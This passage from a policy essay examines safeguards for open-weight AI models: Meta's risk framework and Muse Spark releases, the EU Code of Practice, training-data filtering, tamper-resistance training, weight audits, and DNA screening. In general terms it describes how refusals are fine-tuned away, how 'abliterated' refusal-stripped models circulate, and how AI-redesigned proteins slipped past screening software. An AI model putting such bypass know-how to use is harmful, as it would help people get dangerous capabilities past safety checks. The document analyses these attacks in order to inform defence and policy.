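Meta's current policy comes closer to this rule. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, commits the company to rating a model's risk before applying any safeguards. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as the spread of biological weapons. Meta will release such a model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower".

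Meta tests those safeguards differently depending on the release. It considers attackers who try to trick a hosted model through an API, and for published weights it also considers attackers who can train the model further. Anyone who can do that can also leave out a filter, so the policy implies that an optional filter doesn't count as protection against them, though Meta doesn't state this.

One of Meta's example criteria is poorly suited to open-weight models. A model above the moderate level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test about biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when attackers use typical methods of getting around refusals. These rates are reasonable to measure in a hosted model, but anyone with the weights can train refusals away, and Meta gives no figure for how much further training the refusals must withstand.

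Meta's rule for a high-risk model was "Do not release" in the 2025 version of its policy and is now "Deploy with mitigations". Meta also lowered the threshold for classifying a model as high-risk, which used to require that the model "uniquely enable" an attack, so the new policy is not simply weaker. For open weights, the two rules should usually lead to the same decision, because so few safeguards work against an attacker who has the weights.

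Muse Spark is an example of why the form of release matters. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* could not rule out high chemical and biological risk from this hosted model without safeguards, and its rating of moderate or lower depended on them. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* gives a later hosted version the same rating, again after several layers of safeguards.

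In October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it built from version 1.2. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because people would use it outside the controls on Meta's own services. Safety training is the right kind of safeguard to add because it comes with the weights. But PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced on the day of release that a free software package supported further training of the model. Developers need such software to adapt the model, but people can also misuse it to weaken the safety training.

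The ratings of the hosted versions therefore can't simply carry over to the open one. Meta promises to update its published risk assessment when it moves a model from closed to open release. The update would be convincing only if it showed how dangerous Muse Spark Open becomes after a capable attacker retrains it.

Outside scrutiny of such decisions is limited. The Trump administration told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two sources cited in a Reuters report, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (The Straits Times, 2026). Zuckerberg has promised a check inside Meta instead. The company's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

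### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Developers who sign agree to use safeguards that can withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and to consider how they will release the model.

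The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, giving other companies safety tools, and holding the weights back at first. A developer can therefore list a published filter among its safeguards. But the Code also requires safeguards to withstand attack, which a filter can't do when the attacker holds the weights, so the developer needs something else for that risk. The Code doesn't forbid open release. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025, but the Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign.

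In the same month, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reviewed how the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom were responding to advanced open-weight models. They concluded that existing rules were not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose built-in safeguards people can bypass.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering harmful material out of the training text, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, can still protect against misuse after someone removes a model's refusals, because the model never learned the filtered material.

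The main evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents and a small classifier to check them, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text. The models resisted attacks that fine-tuned them on material related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. According to the UK AI Security Institute, filtering was more than ten times as effective against this kind of attack as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance.

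Casper and colleagues also report that filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it removed many harmless documents too. Casper and his co-author Kyle O'Brien both worked on *Deep Ignorance*, and the Institute helped to run it, so their support for filtering is not independent. But the Institute notes that Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

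Casper and colleagues, however, cite OpenAI's worst-case study as finding that a form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They suggest that success depends on details of the method, which developers rarely publish. A developer therefore has to attack the finished model and see what the model can learn before claiming that its filtering works.

Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or general behaviour. It might keep much of virology out of a model, but it won't stop the model from writing abusive messages. In cybersecurity, it could also remove knowledge that defenders need. It is also unclear whether results from a model with 6.9 billion parameters apply to one with hundreds of billions, which may be better at inferring dangerous information from harmless text.

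Someone misusing a filtered model can also supply the knowledge it lacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer. An agent that can search the web might find such a text itself. Casper and colleagues think a model ignorant of a field may search for information about it less effectively, as a human novice does, but they knew of no direct test on large models. If they are right, filtering would hinder a novice much more than a trained biologist, who already knows which papers to provide.

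### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also try to suppress dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack is less effective. This would be useful for models that already exist, since filtering their data would mean retraining them from scratch.

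Defences against tampering don't work well so far. Researchers who propose them often report that they survive fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, even the best fail after several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Many were also built to withstand only a narrow range of attacks, while an attacker can fine-tune the model, delete parts of the network, merge it with another model or use other methods.

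The number of training steps needed to break a defence can make breaking it sound more expensive than it is. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material may be harder, but nobody knows by how much.

Many misusers also don't need to remove the safeguards themselves, because they can download a copy that someone else has already modified. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models that have been modified to remove their refusals. Tamper-resistance can therefore delay the first misuse, but it protects little once a modified copy is circulating.

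### Audits with full access to the weights

In a full-access audit, outside testers receive the weights and try to make the model as dangerous as they can, much as OpenAI's own researchers did with gpt-oss. The audit gives the developer a reason to delay or cancel the release while that is still possible, but it doesn't make the model safer. The UK AI Security Institute considers these audits and training data filtering two of the most important techniques for open-weight models.

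Few developers publish results of this kind. When they wrote their paper, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it with fine-tuning before release. OpenAI did that work itself and METR reviewed the method, so it was not a full independent audit. Meta now promises to train a model in the relevant dangerous field before publishing its weights, to find the upper limit of what the model can do.

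A test that allows too few attempts can still make a model look safer than it is. Meta begins its cybersecurity assessment with fairly simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower without running harder tests. But someone with a private copy can try hundreds of times. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt. It then has a 40% chance of solving it within ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 99% chance within a hundred (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). An audit of open weights should allow far more than ten attempts at tasks an attacker can retry unnoticed.

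An audit also describes only what testers could do at the time. Better tools and training methods may appear a year later, and they will work on the copies people have already downloaded.

### Releasing in stages, or keeping the weights

In a staged release, such as Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3, the developer hosts the model before releasing the weights, so it can study how people use the model while it can still change or withdraw it. Hosting is a good way to find accidents and unexpected uses, but a patient person who plans to misuse the model has good reason to wait until they can download it.

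Some ways of publishing a model leave the developer with some control, so the model isn't open-weight in the usual sense. A developer can publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server, so that users can't run the whole model on their own. Casper and colleagues write that the user's computer then has to exchange data with the server for every token, which slows the model down, and that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small. Another proposal is to publish the model in encrypted form and let only the developer prepare inputs for it, but existing systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters.

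If a model is too dangerous to release openly even with these measures, the developer can keep the weights private and offer it only as a hosted service. The UK AI Security Institute calls this a potentially strong defence against many of the risks that open release creates. However, it prevents people from running the model themselves, even when they have good reasons to, as Hugging Face did during its investigation.

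Withholding a model also protects less when someone else publishes a similar one. It may then delay misuse by only a few months, which can be enough to fix software flaws but not to prepare a country for a new biological threat.

### Screening DNA orders

Some protections don't involve the model. Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. Many DNA manufacturers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. They question or refuse suspicious orders, whichever model, if any, the customer used.

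This check constrains people who hold a model's weights because someone else controls the material. But in much of the world screening is voluntary, so a customer can look for a company that doesn't do it. Laboratories can also buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The updated software caught most but not all of the redesigned versions.

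DNA screening does not protect against chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Controls on the sale of certain chemicals play a similar role for chemical weapons. Cyberattacks involve no equivalent purchase to block, so the closest substitute is to fix software vulnerabilities faster than attackers can exploit them.

### The argument over open release

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case for putting defences outside the model, arguing that whether an output is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. A phishing email may read like any other business email, and the danger comes from the link or attachment that someone adds later. They would rather rely on defences such as email scanners than expect a model to detect the sender's purpose.

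The argument for relying on defences outside the model holds for requests that look the same whatever their purpose. Anthropic's filter let through a grant application on orthopoxviruses for this reason. The argument also counts against relying on refusals alone. It is less convincing where outside defences are weak and the knowledge is scarce. A model that lacks a dangerous skill lacks it in every context, so a developer can still reduce some risks by changing the model.

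The more than 70 companies that signed the July 2026 letter accept that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks". But they argue, in a passage CBS News quoted, that open models "broaden defensive capability, increase transparency, and allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated". Dario Amodei doubts that openness makes safeguards easier to develop.

Each side has a point. Open weights let any researcher look for ways around a model's safeguards, and work such as *Deep Ignorance* depends on being able to study a model's weights. But only a host can fix a weakness for every user, because people who misuse an open-weight model will keep the old version.

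Zuckerberg argues for openness mainly because he thinks the biggest risk from AI is one organisation having too much control over it. In an August 2026 essay, quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he wrote that restricting open-source models "would be a mistake". Filters and audits don't address this concern, because if only a few companies can run the most capable models, those companies also decide who may use them and for what.

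But he doesn't defend releasing everything. On a podcast in 2024, he said a significant change in AI capabilities might make open release unsafe (Fortune, 2025). Meta also keeps its more powerful Muse Wonder models on its own services, according to Arab 48, though a company may also do that for commercial reasons.

So the dispute is partly about which models are too dangerous to publish and who should decide. People who would withhold the most capable models give more weight to the permanence of a release, while those who would publish them give more weight to the defenders and small companies that would otherwise depend on a few hosts. Recognizing that anyone can leave an optional filter off doesn't settle how much added risk is acceptable, but it does mean the filter can't justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without it.
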